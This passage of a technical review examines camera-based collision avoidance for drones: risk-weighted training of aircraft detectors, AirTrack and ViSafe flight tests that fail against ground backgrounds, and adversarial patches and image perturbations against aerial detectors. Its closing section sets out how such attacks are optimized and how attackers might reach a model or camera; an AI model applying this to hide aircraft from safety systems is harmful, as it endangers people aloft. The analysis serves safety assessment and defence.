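| $\alpha = 0$ | 492 ± 6 | 334 ± 102 |
| $\alpha = 0.2$ | 473 ± 18 | 500 ± 0 |
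| $\alpha = 0.5$ | 486 ± 12 | 404 ± 86 |
| $\alpha = 0.8$ | 489 ± 8 | 438 ± 59 |
| $\alpha = 0.99$ | 391 ± 59 | 273 ± 65 |

The two columns aren't comparable because the networks had 10,000 examples for the risk term and only 50 for the weighted images. Within each column, extreme pessimism gave a worse result than moderate values of $\alpha$. Corso and colleagues think this is because, if the worst always happens, no state can be made safe, so training doesn't favor accuracy in any state. The results for moderate values show no clear pattern, so a designer would have to find a good $\alpha$ by trial.

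### The aircraft experiment

To detect aircraft, Corso and colleagues used YOLOv5s, a 7.2-million-parameter model that is older and smaller than the related AVOIDDS detector. They trained the baseline on 10,000 X-Plane 11 images from around Palo Alto, with intruders placed at random in the camera's view. Three other versions used the added risk term, risk-weighted images, or both. They trained each version three times and tested it in 1,000 simulated encounters.

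The encounters closely resemble those in AVOIDDS, though both aircraft fly more slowly, at 45 to 55 m/s. The ownship again gets the intruder's true position and motion after a detection. Precision and recall come from a separate set of 1,000 images with intruders at random positions.

| Training | Precision | Recall | NMACs compared with baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.78 ± 0.04 | 0.38 ± 0.03 | – |
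| Added risk term | 0.82 ± 0.03 | 0.37 ± 0.02 | slightly fewer |
| Risk-weighted images | 0.77 ± 0.01 | 0.39 ± 0.01 | 33% fewer |
| Both | 0.79 ± 0.01 | 0.39 ± 0.01 | 37% fewer |

Nearly all the improvement came from the choice of training images. With only three training runs per version, the difference between the 33% and 37% reductions may well be due to chance. In her thesis defence, *Safe Machine Learning-Based Perception via Closed-Loop Analysis*, Katz (2023) described the reduction as "up to 37%" because that was the best version's result.

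If each of the 1,000 test images contains one intruder, the precision and recall figures imply that the baseline found about 380 intruders and drew about 107 wrong boxes, while the version with both changes found about 390 and drew about 104. The two networks therefore score almost the same on these measures, although the second is safer. Since it found hardly any more aircraft overall, it must have found more of those that mattered in the encounters.

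The scores also help to rule out the possibility that the safer network simply reported aircraft more readily, since this would normally have lowered its precision. But precision on images that contain an intruder is an incomplete measure of extra alerts, because a drone spends most of its flight with no aircraft nearby. Corso and colleagues did not report how often each network raises an alarm in an empty sky, and they did not count alerts during the encounters. In one encounter that they plot, the risk-trained network detects the intruder earlier and more often than the baseline. This is desirable there, but it could also mean more manoeuvring in encounters that would have ended safely.

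They left false alarms out of the risk function, reasoning that false alarms make the system less efficient but don't affect collision risk. That holds in their encounter set, where every flight path already leads to an NMAC, but not in general, because unneeded manoeuvres can cause NMACs.

### What the 37% depends on

Part of the gain may come from training on images that resemble the test encounters, rather than from the risk weights. The baseline trained on intruders at random positions and orientations, including many flying across the camera aircraft's path or away from it. To turn risk-weighted states into images, Corso and colleagues sampled speeds and headings from the same ranges as in the test encounters, so the risk-trained networks trained on approaching aircraft like those in the test. Training on a third set of images, drawn from the same encounters but without risk weights,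 would have shown how much the weights contributed.

A relative reduction also doesn't show whether a system is safe enough. When every encounter in a set would end in an NMAC without avoidance, a 37% cut brings the risk ratio below 0.30 only if the baseline was already below about 0.48. Even then, the result would not show compliance with ASTM's limit, because the experiment defined an NMAC differently and included no safe encounters.

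The risk weights are also specific to the conditions behind the error model, which accounts for geometry but not for haze, low sun or terrain. Suppose a single detection is enough to start an escape, and the network has three more chances after the current image. If it detects the aircraft in 80% of images, independently each time, a miss in the current image leaves a 0.8% chance that it will miss all three. If haze reduces the detection rate to 30%, that chance rises to 34%. A miss that hardly matters in clear air is therefore dangerous in haze, but training with the clear-air weights penalizes it only lightly. Risk-driven training might still help in haze, since early detection is useful in any weather. Corso and colleagues didn't test this, and the AVOIDDS comparison, which did vary the weather, used conventionally trained detectors.

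The avoidance logic matters just as much. If a heavier drone could climb at only 4 m/s, it would need 12.5 seconds to gain 50 m, and the critical distance would double to about 1,250 m. A detector trained for the faster-climbing drone would concentrate on intruders that are too close for the heavier one. Recalculating the risk function takes little computation, and each training run took only about 11 hours, so a developer could retrain the detector for each new aircraft or controller.

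A higher $\alpha$ offers some protection against a wrong error model. Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015) proved in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* that minimizing CVaR is equivalent to minimizing the expected cost under the worst modelling errors within a fixed limit. CVaR averages only the worst $1-\alpha$ of outcomes, so it gives each of them $1/(1-\alpha)$ times its original weight, which sets the limit. With $\alpha = 0.8$, it allows for bad outcomes being up to five times as likely as the model predicts.

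Correlated misses can easily be more likely than the risk function allows for. If the error model gives a 50% chance of a miss in each image and treats the misses as independent, ten misses in a row have a probability of about 1 in 1,000. With $\alpha = 0.8$, the risk function allows for a probability of about 1 in 200. Against a hillside that hides the intruder throughout the approach, ten misses in a row may be almost certain. The model treats misses as independent because it makes the Markov assumption that errors depend only on the present state. Corso and colleagues say this assumption also limits the method's use for systems that filter detections over time, as any system with a tracker does. Katz listed dependence on history as a topic for future work.

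Deliberate attacks fit the model even less well. An attacker who can hide an aircraft for only a few seconds does the most harm in the states that the risk function weights most heavily. Setting $\alpha$ close to 1 makes the calculation consider the worst sequence of errors, but this may not prepare the network for such an attack. If the calculation assumes that the network will miss the aircraft in every later image, detecting it once now makes little difference, so the risk function no longer indicates which detections matter. The weak pendulum results at $\alpha = 0.99$ fit this explanation.

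Corso and colleagues say that their method does not guarantee safety and that a system trained with it needs further testing. A guarantee would require proven limits on the network's errors, but their model contains only estimates of how often they occur.

### Later work on roads and on aircraft

Researchers have since applied similar ideas to cars. In *A Safety-Adapted Loss for Pedestrian Detection in Automated Driving* (2024), the training loss gives extra weight to pedestrians the car could soon hit, based on their distance and a worst-case estimate of the time to collision. Two standard detectors trained this way on nuScenes, a collection of real driving images, missed fewer of these pedestrians and did no worse on the others. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (2026) describes a related loss for the position of the bounding box, which penalizes errors most in the parts of an object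 that matter most to the car's safety.

The pedestrian result is encouraging because it comes from real images, but its weights would need to change for aircraft. A score that rises as the time to collision falls gives the most weight to the last moments before impact. This makes sense for cars, because braking late can still make an accident less severe. But a detection is probably useless when two aircraft are two seconds from colliding, which is why Corso and colleagues' weights are low there.

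No published work appears to have tested risk-driven training on real aircraft images or in flight. Follow-up work on aircraft has concentrated on the error model. In *Efficient Determination of Safety Requirements for Perception Systems*, Katz, Corso and colleagues (2023) replaced each of the baseline and risk-trained networks with a deliberately pessimistic model, in which the chance of detection falls linearly with distance. Across 200 encounters, the models produced more NMACs than the real networks but preserved the trends in safety. A crude error model may therefore be good enough to compare detectors, at least in the simulator that supplied its data.

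Katz and colleagues then used such models to work out how good a detector has to be. They varied the detection probability, how quickly it falls with distance, and the camera's field of view, and looked for combinations that keep the probability of an NMAC below 0.3. Checking all 3,528 combinations with 10,000 encounters each takes about 35 million simulated encounters. Their search method needs far fewer because it uses the results for one combination to help assess similar ones, and stops testing a combination once there is enough confidence that it is safe. In *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling*, Innes and Ramamoorthy (2022) had also used error models to test a car's automatic braking with fewer simulations. They made dangerous errors more frequent in the simulation and corrected for this when calculating the probability of failure.

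A developer could use this kind of requirement before training any network. In the Katz team's version, however, detection depends only on distance and field of view, so an intruder against the sky is as likely to be detected as one against a forest at the same distance. In the Canadian flights, detection differed greatly between aircraft above and below the horizon.

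## Carnegie Mellon's flight tests and the failure below the horizon

The Canadian trial showed that a commercial camera system missed every aircraft below the horizon, but it couldn't show why. The Carnegie Mellon system has the same weakness, and the cause is easier to investigate because its developers have published the design, the source of the training images and the results of simulated and real encounters.

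### Amazon's images of real aircraft

The training images come from a public competition that Amazon's drone delivery division, Prime Air, ran with the company AIcrowd in 2021. Amazon's *Airborne Object Tracking Dataset* (AOT) contains 4,943 flight sequences of about two minutes each, recorded at ten images a second. More than half of its 5.9 million images show no airborne object, so researchers can also use it to count false alarms in an empty sky. According to AIcrowd's *Airborne Object Tracking Challenge*, two aircraft fitted with sensors flew planned encounters at many distances, closing speeds and angles. The cameras also recorded other nearby traffic.

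These aircraft are much farther away than those in AVOIDDS. *AirTrack* (Ghosh, Patrikar and colleagues, 2022) reports that, of the aircraft whose distance is known, the middle half are 600 to 2,000 m away. The smallest cover four pixels of a five-million-pixel greyscale image. About 80% are above the horizon, 19% below it and 1% on it. Visibility is good in 69% of the sequences, medium in 26% and poor in 5%.

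### AirTrack, the detector

Ghosh and colleagues trained AirTrack on these images, and it later became the detection part of ViSafe. AirTrack's frame-alignment network uses only the lower middle of the image, because plain sky has few features for measuring camera motion. For three-quarters of the network's training examples, the researchers warped an image by a random amount, so they already knew the correct alignment. The rest were successive frames from real flights.

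The second detection pass uses 512-by-512-pixel crops around the four strongest peaks. Both passes estimate the logarithm of distance, so a 10% error carries the same penalty at 200 m as at 2 km. The median range error stayed within 15% out to 1.5 km.

The classifier that rejects false alarms was trained on the detector's mistakes. Adding it cut false detections from 0.0111 to 0.0018 per image and lowered recall only from 0.478 to 0.463. At ten images a second, the lower rate still produces about 65 false detections an hour from one camera, though a tracker can discard those that last for a single frame. Developers can retrain the classifier quickly for a new location without retraining the detector, but this helps only with false alarms, since the classifier can't recover aircraft that the detector missed.

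AirTrack also estimates the time until the aircraft are closest, without using distance. An intruder's apparent width is inversely proportional to its range, so if its box has area $a_i$ at time $t_i$ and $a_j$ at time $t_j$, the time remaining is

$$t = \frac{t_j - t_i}{\sqrt{a_j/a_i} - 1}$$

If the box becomes 10% wider in one second, the aircraft will meet in ten seconds. Small measurement errors can distort this estimate when the intruder is far away. When a box is 14 pixels wide, a one-pixel error in its width can look like 7% growth, which over one second would mean a collision in 14 seconds.

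With the classifier on, AirTrack found the aircraft in only 46% of images but detected 96% of encounters. An encounter counted as detected if the system tracked the intruder for at least three seconds before it came within 2,000 ft (610 m). Siam-MOT, the leading alternative, detected 94%. In the original competition, AIcrowd reported a rate of 67% for its Siam-MOT baseline, so these rates depend heavily on the test data and settings.

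Ghosh and colleagues say that AirTrack satisfies the 2020 edition of ASTM's F3442, which sets the range at which a system must track an intruder with 95% probability. They treated recall as that probability and found that it stayed above 95% up to 700 m. The required range depends on how fast the drone flies and turns. Of the five combinations of speed and turn rate they list, AirTrack meets the requirement for one and almost meets it for another, which needs 703 m. The other three need 963 to 1,222 m, so the claim applies only to drones that turn quickly.

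The 95% figure also combines aircraft seen against the sky with those seen against the ground. Over the full test, recall was 0.59 above the horizon and 0.36 below it, with a precision of 0.99 for both. If 19% of the aircraft within 700 m were below the horizon, AirTrack could miss a quarter of them and still reach 95% overall, provided it found all the others.

The flight tests in the AirTrack study covered only perception, and AirTrack did not steer the aircraft carrying the cameras. The researchers mounted the cameras on a Cessna that flew among ordinary traffic and on a drone that flew towards a Bell helicopter, then labelled the recordings by hand.

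### ViSafe's controller and its guarantee

ViSafe connects the detector to the flight controls. Its 1.6 kg payload has six cameras that cover 220° horizontally and 48° vertically. Kapoor and colleagues ran detection on only two of them. The software converts each detection into a position relative to the ownship, so a track can continue when an intruder moves between cameras' views.

The avoidance logic uses a control barrier function, a formula that gives each situation a number showing whether it is safe. ViSafe's version is

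$$h = c + d_{\min}^{\,n} - d^{\,n} - k\dot d$$

Here $d$ is the horizontal distance between the aircraft, $\dot d$ is its rate of change, which is negative when the aircraft are approaching, and $d_{\min}$ is the smallest distance allowed. The developers tuned the constants to $c = 0.01$, $n = 0.3$ and $k = 0.2$. A situation is safe when $h$ is zero or less. The formula includes closing speed because a turn or a change of speed doesn't alter the distance immediately.

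The controller must always choose a manoeuvre that satisfies

$$\dot h \le -\lambda h$$

with $\lambda = 0.2$. If $h$ is −5, it may rise by at most 1 per second. At −1 it may rise by only 0.2 per second, and at 0 it may not rise at all, so the ownship cannot leave the safe region. Fifty times a second, the controller looks for the turn rate and change of speed that meet this condition while departing least from the planned flight.

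This guarantee requires correct values of $d$ and $\dot d$ throughout the encounter, and the controller has neither while the detector misses the intruder. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee holds only if perception is always accurate. They nevertheless claim "provably safe runtime guarantees" in their abstract, which fairly describes the controller alone but not the complete system.

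The ownship must also start in the safe region, but it may already be outside that region when the camera first detects an intruder. Suppose $d_{\min}$ is 20 m and ViSafe first detects a head-on intruder at 287 m, with the aircraft closing at 20 m/s. With distances in metres, the published constants give $h \approx 1.0$, which is unsafe. At that closing speed, $h$ is zero when the intruder is about 500 m away. From an unsafe start, the condition forces $h$ back down towards zero, which may well prevent a collision, but the proof that the ownship never leaves the safe region does not apply.

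The proof also assumes that the intruder flies at constant velocity and doesn't react to the ownship, and that both aircraft move only horizontally. Because the drone's turning and acceleration are limited, sometimes no permitted command may satisfy the condition. Kapoor and colleagues dealt with this by tuning the constants for their drone.

### How far away ViSafe can see

The developers estimated ViSafe's reliable range from AirTrack's results. They used the Bell 407 helicopter, which measures 4.27 m diagonally from the front. With a focal length of about 2,285 pixels, it covers

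$$\frac{2285 \times 4.27}{700} \approx 14 \text{ pixels}$$

at 700 m, the limit for a 95% probability of a track. If every intruder needs 14 pixels, the greatest reliable range for one of frontal size $l$ is

$$d_{\max} = \frac{2285}{14}\,l \approx 163\,l$$

This gives 287 m for the slower intruder, a six-rotor drone, and 525 m for the faster one, a larger fixed-wing drone. Head-on, the slower drone closes at 20 m/s and the faster one at 40 m/s, which leaves 14.4 and 13.1 seconds respectively. A drone half a metre across would have to come within 82 m, only four seconds away at 20 m/s.

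These ranges may be too long. The 700 m figure comes from the AOT images, which show aircraft against both sky and ground, so 14 pixels is unlikely to be enough for every intruder in every background. The calculation also seems to use the wrong image size. A focal length of 2,285 pixels matches the payload's 48° vertical view if the image is 2,048 pixels high, but ViSafe's network receives images only 1,024 pixels high. At that size, each intruder covers half as many pixels. If the network still needs 14, the ranges fall to about 143 and 262 m, and the warning times to about seven seconds. It might work with fewer pixels, but researchers would have to test that.

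### Simulated encounters and real flights

Kapoor and colleagues built a digital twin of their test airfield, a detailed 3D model based on maps and satellite images. A desktop computer generated the camera views and sent them to the drone's onboard computer, which ran the same software as in flight. The researchers combined ten weather and lighting conditions with three types of encounter and two intruder heights, one above the horizon and one below it. They ran each of the 60 combinations 200 times, for 12,000 runs in total.

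They then flew a smaller set of encounters with real drones. Without ViSafe, every simulated and real encounter would have violated the chosen separation distance. The table shows how many still did with ViSafe active. The last two rows cover the same runs as the three rows above them, grouped by intruder height.

| Encounter | Violations in simulation | Violations in flight |
|---|---|---|
| Head-on, closing at 20 m/s | 2,213 of 4,000 | 2 of 4 |
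| Overtaking, closing at 5 m/s | 1,759 of 4,000 | 1 of 4 |
| Crossing, closing at 11 m/s | 2,099 of 4,000 | 1 of 4 |
| All three, intruder above horizon | 605 of 6,000 | 0 of 6 |
| All three, intruder below horizon | 5,466 of 6,000 | 4 of 6 |
| Head-on, closing at 40 m/s | – | 0 of 2 |
| Head-on, closing at 20 m/s, second site | – | 0 of 3 |

Some of the probabilities published for the real flights don't match the counts, which are more reliable. For the first head-on test, the study reports two violations in four flights but gives a probability of 0.33.

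The background mattered far more than the type of encounter. In simulation, ViSafe failed in 10% of runs with the intruder above the horizon and 91% with it below. The real flights suggest the same pattern. All four violations occurred among the six below-horizon flights, which would happen only about 3% of the time if height made no difference. The average closest distance does not show this difference, since it was 59 m in the above-horizon flights and 60 m in the below-horizon flights. But the distance varied much more in the below-horizon flights, where a few large avoidance turns probably offset the flights in which ViSafe reacted late or not at all.

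The result at 40 m/s (144 km/h) is promising because few camera systems have steered a drone clear of anything approaching so fast, but it comes from only two flights. Even after six flights without a violation, the true failure rate could be as high as about 39%, at 95% confidence. The flights also can't support the researchers' view that the digital twin gives a conservative estimate. If the simulated failure rates were correct, there would be a 53% chance of no violations in six flights above the horizon and a 9% chance of four or fewer failures in six flights below it.

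None of these failure rates is a risk ratio in ASTM's sense, because Kapoor and colleagues set their own separation distance, which also seems to have varied between tests. At the second site, flights whose closest distance averaged 39 m counted as safe, while crossing flights without ViSafe counted as violations at an average of 47 m. In every real-flight test, ViSafe's average closest distance was between 39 and 72 m, well inside the 152 m (500 ft) horizontal limit for a standard NMAC. A smaller distance is reasonable for two small drones, but these tests don't show that ViSafe can keep the standard distance from a crewed aircraft.

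### Why the ground breaks the track

Kapoor and colleagues attribute the failure mainly to the moving background, which prevents ViSafe from establishing a consistent track. Frame alignment works best when the whole background shifts in a simple way. From a low-flying drone, nearby trees move across the image faster than distant fields, so a single correction leaves parts of the background moving as an intruder would. The intruder's contrast also changes, so a dark aircraft may stand out over a pale road and almost disappear over a wood half a second later.

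If the tracker has to start a new track each time the aircraft fades and reappears, the controller never has a steady estimate to act on.

AirTrack's results suggest that missed detections are the underlying problem, at least in the AOT images. Track labels switched less often below the horizon (0.0011 times per image) than above it (0.0073), whereas they should switch more often below it if the tracker were confusing one object with another. Part of that drop is because fewer detections give the tracker fewer chances to switch.

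The developers also suggest that the network learned a shortcut, which is plausible because four-fifths of the aircraft in its training data are above the horizon. But the ViSafe tests can't distinguish this from the simpler explanation that aircraft are harder to see against the ground. The dataset still has many below-horizon examples. If the 19% share applies to all 3.3 million labels, there are about 630,000, though many show the same encounter a tenth of a second apart. Retraining AirTrack on the same total number of aircraft, split equally above and below the horizon, would help test the shortcut explanation. If recall below the horizon rose sharply, the imbalance would be a large part of the cause.

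### The claim of robustness to weather

Kapoor and colleagues also claim that ViSafe is robust to weather and lighting, because the aircraft closed more slowly on average with ViSafe than without it in all ten simulated conditions. This shows that ViSafe often reacted, but aircraft can close more slowly and still pass too near each other. The researchers also report that some conditions caused detection and tracking failures and raised the risk ratio.

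The published totals don't show how bad the worst condition was. ViSafe failed in 605 of the 6,000 runs with the intruder above the horizon, with 600 runs in each of ten conditions. It may have failed about 10% of the time in every condition, or almost always in one and hardly ever in the other nine. These possibilities would lead to very different operating limits. The conditions varied only in cloud and time of day, as in AVOIDDS, so the runs didn't test ViSafe in fog or snow.

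Rebecca Martin, whose research the ViSafe paper cites for the shortcut explanation, reported in a talk at the CMU Robotics Institute that detect-and-avoid networks do not generalize well to light and weather missing from their training data. She tried altering the images before detection and training the network to be more robust. These methods raised recall up to sevenfold under strong assumptions, but helped only marginally under realistic ones.

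### Other tests and possible remedies

*Below Horizon Aircraft Detection Using Deep Learning for Vision-Based Sense and Avoid* (James, Ford and Molloy, 2019) presented a method for detecting aircraft below the horizon three years before AirTrack. Kapoor and colleagues plan to make more use of motion over several frames, which could help the system keep tracking an aircraft that briefly fades into the background. They also want to redesign the barrier function to allow for perception errors and ignore inputs unlike the training data. That could stop a false alarm from triggering a manoeuvre, but it would not detect an intruder the network had missed.

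Event cameras might help in difficult light. They record changes in brightness at each pixel, called events, as they occur, instead of taking complete pictures at fixed intervals, and they work across a very wide range of brightness. Jiang, He and colleagues (2026), in *AE-UAV*, recorded 178 sequences of other drones from a flying drone, by day and by night, and tested six detectors on them. The detectors performed worst at night and when the drones met head-on. A head-on intruder hardly moves across the image, so it probably triggers few events. The ground's apparent motion triggers events across much of the image, so event cameras may not solve the problem below the horizon either.

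Dadkhah Tehrani, Weintraub and colleagues (2026) changed the avoidance logic in *Vision-based Non-Cooperative Intruder Detect and Avoid using Deep Learning Techniques*. They trained a second network by trial and error to choose a manoeuvre from the intruder's position in the image, without a reliable distance. The method worked in simulation and could reduce the harm from poor range estimates, but it still relies on the detector to find the intruder.

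Cameras on the ground have a steady background. DroneLife (2026) describes a trial in which drones and a helicopter flew past Thirdeye's optical system, both above and below the horizon, to compare its detection with a human observer's. But a fixed installation protects only the area around it, so it can't replace an onboard system on a long flight.

Operators could also limit where a drone flies. Over flat terrain, an intruder appears above the horizon when it is higher than the drone, so a drone that stays low will see most crewed aircraft against the sky. At ViSafe's simulated failure rates, the overall failure rate stays below 0.30 only if fewer than about a quarter of the dangerous encounters involve an intruder below the horizon. The Canadian results gave a similar limit of 28%. Hills would make even low flight less safe, because they can appear behind an aircraft that is higher than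 the drone.

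## Hiding an aircraft from a detector: printed patterns and altered images

Trees behind an intruder can hide it from a detector, and someone could also hide an aircraft deliberately, either by printing a pattern on it or by altering the images before the detector processes them. A limited search of arXiv found no published attack on an air-to-air detector used for collision avoidance, though one may have appeared elsewhere. The available evidence comes from related detectors, most of which detect cars and trucks from above, so it applies to detect and avoid only by analogy.

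### The attack as an optimization problem

Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce its loss. An attacker leaves the weights alone and adjusts the image to increase the loss. If $x$ is the image, $y$ the correct output, $h$ the detector and $L$ the loss, an adversarial perturbation is a change $\delta$ that solves

$$\max_{\delta} \; L(h(x+\delta),\, y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

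The constraint means that no pixel may change by more than $\varepsilon$. Without it, the attacker could replace the picture with empty sky. When $\varepsilon$ is small, a person may not notice the change. An attacker who wants the detector to miss the aircraft minimizes the loss for an output that contains no aircraft.

An adversarial patch $P$ may have any colours, but it covers only a small region. It also has to work in many images, so the attacker maximizes an average:

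$$\max_{P} \; \mathbb{E}_{x,t}\left[L(h(A(x,P,t)),\, y)\right]$$

Here $A$ applies $t$, a random change in size, angle, position or brightness, to the patch and pastes it into image $x$. Averaging over these changes makes the pattern less dependent on one exact view.

A pattern printed in advance has to work across many images, which makes it much weaker than a change calculated for each one. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, attacked a network that labels each pixel of an overhead image as vehicle or background. When they optimized a separate roof pattern for each of 24 images, the network lost 47% of the vehicle's pixels in addition to those under the pattern. With a single pattern optimized for all vehicles, this additional loss was only 6.5%.

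### What attackers know and what they can reach

A white-box attacker has the network's design and weights, and can calculate how each pixel affects the output. A black-box attacker sees only the outputs and has to learn from repeated trials. Attackers can also optimize a pattern against a network they own and hope it works on another.

Shrestha, Pathak and Viegas (2023), in *Towards a Robust Adversarial Patch Attack Against Unmanned Aerial Vehicles Object Detection*, used drone images of vehicles and people to test whether digital patches designed to fool one network also fool others. The patches succeeded up to 80% of the time against the network they were designed for, up to 75% against networks trained from different starting weights, and up to 78% against a different architecture. Keeping the weights secret may therefore give little protection if the attacker can obtain a closely related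 network.

Attackers also differ in what they can reach:

- Someone with access only to the scene can put a pattern on the intruder or elsewhere in view, without touching the ownship.
- Someone who can touch the camera could put a translucent film on the lens. The film would be out of focus, so it could add only a coarse pattern, but that pattern would appear in every frame.
- Someone with access to the image data can change pixels after the camera has recorded them.
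- Someone with access to the training data or model file can corrupt the detector before it ever flies.

van Lier, den Hollander and Kuijf (2024), in *Adversarial AI image perturbation attack invariant to object scale and type*, describe how an attacker might gain deeper access. An insider could leak the model, or a thief could recover it from captured hardware. Changing the images then requires access only to the camera or its data stream, perhaps through a software update, a supplier or a maintenance visit. The researchers, who work at the Dutch research organization TNO, consider such attacks on well-protected military systems unlikely but potentially severe.

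Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models*, argue that an intruder in a computer network can probably do something more destructive than alter pixels. On a drone, someone who can rewrite the images may also be able to rewrite the flight commands. This argument is weaker if the attacker controls only a camera unit with no access to the flight controls.

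The threat is also narrower because most pilots want other aircraft to see them. A pattern that hides an intruder mainly suits someone who wants to cause a collision or approach unnoticed, and an uncrewed intruder would let them attempt either without risking a pilot.

### Results on digital images

The TNO study tested whether one faint pattern, added to the whole image, could hide vehicles of different sizes and types. The videos showed nine military and civilian vehicles, 1 to 4.5 km from the cameras, driving in circles. The researchers attacked YOLOv3, an older relative of the YOLO detectors in AVOIDDS, and changed no pixel by more than about 3% of the brightness range.

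A pattern optimized on infrared video at 1.5 km reduced the average mAP at the seven other distances from 0.55 to 0.07. (The abstract gives a median reduction of more than 95%, but the median of the published results for each distance is 90%.) Random noise of the same strength had almost no effect. The optimized pattern reduced mAP by only 16% when its pixels were shuffled, so its effect came mainly from the arrangement of its pixels.

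van Lier and colleagues also optimized patterns on two vehicles and tested them on the other seven. In daytime infrared, mAP fell from 0.62 to 0.02. In visible light, which is closer to what a detect-and-avoid camera records, it fell from 0.70 to 0.19. A pattern designed for visible light reduced mAP by only 7% on daytime infrared images and 2% at night. Each type of image had its own detector, so these tests can't show whether the change of sensor or the change of network protected the detector.

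Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, attacked YOLOv3 with more visible patterns. They inserted the patterns into images of cars on a street, taken from a tenth floor about 40 m up. Without a pattern, mAP was 56.2%. A pattern on the roof reduced it to 6.0%, and strips around the car reduced it to 7.5%. However, the strips lowered the detector's average confidence by 86%, while the roof pattern lowered it by 73%.

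When Woo and Lee simulated rain, fog and other conditions while designing a pattern, mAP fell further in all three placements they tried, but confidence fell less. They conclude from the confidence result that simulating these conditions doesn't make a pattern stronger. Weather alone, with no pattern, reduced mAP from 56.2% to 34.2%.

*Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Deep-Learning Based UAV Detection* (Quaranta, 2025), a master's thesis at the Politecnico di Torino, is the closest of these studies to air-to-air detection because its targets are flying drones. Quaranta digitally covered each drone's visible surface with a repeating pattern and tested three YOLO detectors on 100 photographs. One pattern reduced recall from 0.91 to 0.38 for YOLOv10 and roughly halved it for YOLOv5 and YOLOv8. However, Quaranta left out photographs in which the drone was very small, which are the most relevant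 to collision avoidance.

The thesis also reports a 100% success rate against detectors with a confidence threshold of 0.90. At that threshold, an attack counts as successful even if the detector finds the drone with a confidence of 0.89. At a threshold of 0.50, the success rates were between 53% and 66%. Quaranta's "live video" test was digital too, since he added the pattern to each frame before streaming the video.

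All four studies include random patterns as controls. The table shows one result from each, and the scores are comparable only within a row.

| Target and type of change | Score | No pattern | Random pattern | Optimized pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles 1 to 4.5 km away, faint change to whole image | mAP | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.07 |
| Cars seen from 40 m up, pattern on roof | mAP | 0.56 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
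| Vehicles and people seen from drones, patch on target | mAP | 0.66 | 0.40 | 0.11 |
| Drones, pattern over visible surface | Recall | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.38 |

A random pattern on the target causes between a third and nearly three-quarters of the loss, presumably because it covers features the detector relies on. Faint random noise covers nothing and has no visible effect. A test of a printed patch therefore needs a control patch of the same size. Without one, researchers may credit the design with a loss that any patch would cause.

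### Printed patterns in front of a real camera

Every row of Woo and Lee's physical results matches the results in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2021), which their caption cites. The two papers therefore provide only one physical experiment. Du and colleagues printed the patterns on paper, placed them on or around three cars, and filmed the cars from a building and from a drone 60 m above a car park.

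On the street, the roof patterns reduced the detector's average confidence to between 20% and 34% of its normal level. In the car park, they reduced it to 21%, 51% and 75% for the three cars. The strips around the car were less effective than in the digital test, reducing confidence to 43% and 75% of normal. Woo and Lee suggest that a roof pattern is more robust because it moves with the car, whereas small errors in placing the strips weaken their effect.

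Du and colleagues filmed no random patterns, so their physical test can't show how much of the effect came from the design and how much from covering the car's roof. In their digital car park test, random patterns reduced confidence by 51%. Two of the three printed patterns filmed in the car park did no better, reducing it by 49% and 25%. The street results are stronger evidence that the design matters, since the printed patterns reduced confidence by 66% to 80%, well above the 29% from a random pattern in the digital street test.

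Hartnett and colleagues, by contrast, describe their physical attacks as "entirely ineffective". They filmed a Jeep by drone in the California desert, mostly from 400 ft (122 m), and tested printed patterns against four versions of the Faster R-CNN detector. Different conditions may explain the result. Du and colleagues optimized their patterns on images from their two test sites, taken at similar heights, while Hartnett and colleagues used images from other collections and then filmed from farther away in glare and dust. Hartnett and colleagues acknowledge that they tried few settings and judged some results by eye, so their experiment doesn't rule out printed attacks in general.

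Distance probably explains much of this. In simulation, Shrestha, Mahima and Perera limited their roof patterns to colours a printer could reproduce and detail a camera could resolve. The patterns' success rate against the pixel-labelling network fell from 69% at heights of 19–30 m to 4% at 50–63 m. They report that *Adversarial Patch Camouflage against Aerial Detection* (2020) also found weaker effects at longer range. Against four object detectors, the roof patterns never beat a control of the same size by more than 2.6 percentage points.

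The researchers then printed a pattern and photographed it on model vehicles, at distances equivalent to flying 12 to 49 m above full-size ones. None of the 21 attacks within the simulated height range succeeded. They calculate with 95% confidence that the true success rate is below 13.3%, which doesn't exclude the 12.1% rate from simulation. This limit may be too low, because the photographs cover only seven poses. If attacks on the same pose always succeed or fail together, the limit rises to about 35%.

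Lian, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Contextual adversarial attack against aerial detection in the physical world*, report that patterns placed beside targets, without covering them, can also hide them from overhead detectors in physical tests. An attacker would struggle to do this in flight, because the area around an intruder is either open sky or constantly changing ground.

### How few pixels a patch covers

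Distance limits a patch on an aircraft even more severely. In the Carnegie Mellon work, a helicopter with a frontal size of 4.27 m spans about 14 pixels at 700 m. A patch 1 m wide on that helicopter would span

$$14 \times \frac{1}{4.27} \approx 3.3 \text{ pixels}$$

A square patch would therefore cover only about 11 pixels. Each pixel averages the light from an area about 30 cm across, so finer detail doesn't reach the network. One pair of light and dark stripes needs about 60 cm, and haze, lens blur and vibration would smear it further. Because AirTrack uses greyscale images, differences in colour matter only if they change the brightness.

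In the simulation by Shrestha, Mahima and Perera, the 2 m pattern covered about 36 pixels in each direction at the image scale they designed it for. That is nearly 1,300 pixels in total, 120 times as many as a 1 m patch covers at 700 m, yet the pattern barely affected the detectors. A carefully designed 1 m patch is therefore unlikely to do much better than a plain one at that distance, although nobody appears to have tested this on an air-to-air detector.

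The patch becomes more useful to an attacker at close range. At 100 m, it would span about 23 pixels. Two aircraft closing at 85 m/s would meet just over a second later, so a working system should have detected the intruder and begun its manoeuvre much earlier. But a drone overtaking another with a closing speed of 5 m/s would still have 20 seconds left. In slow encounters, the patch could therefore affect detections that the system needs.

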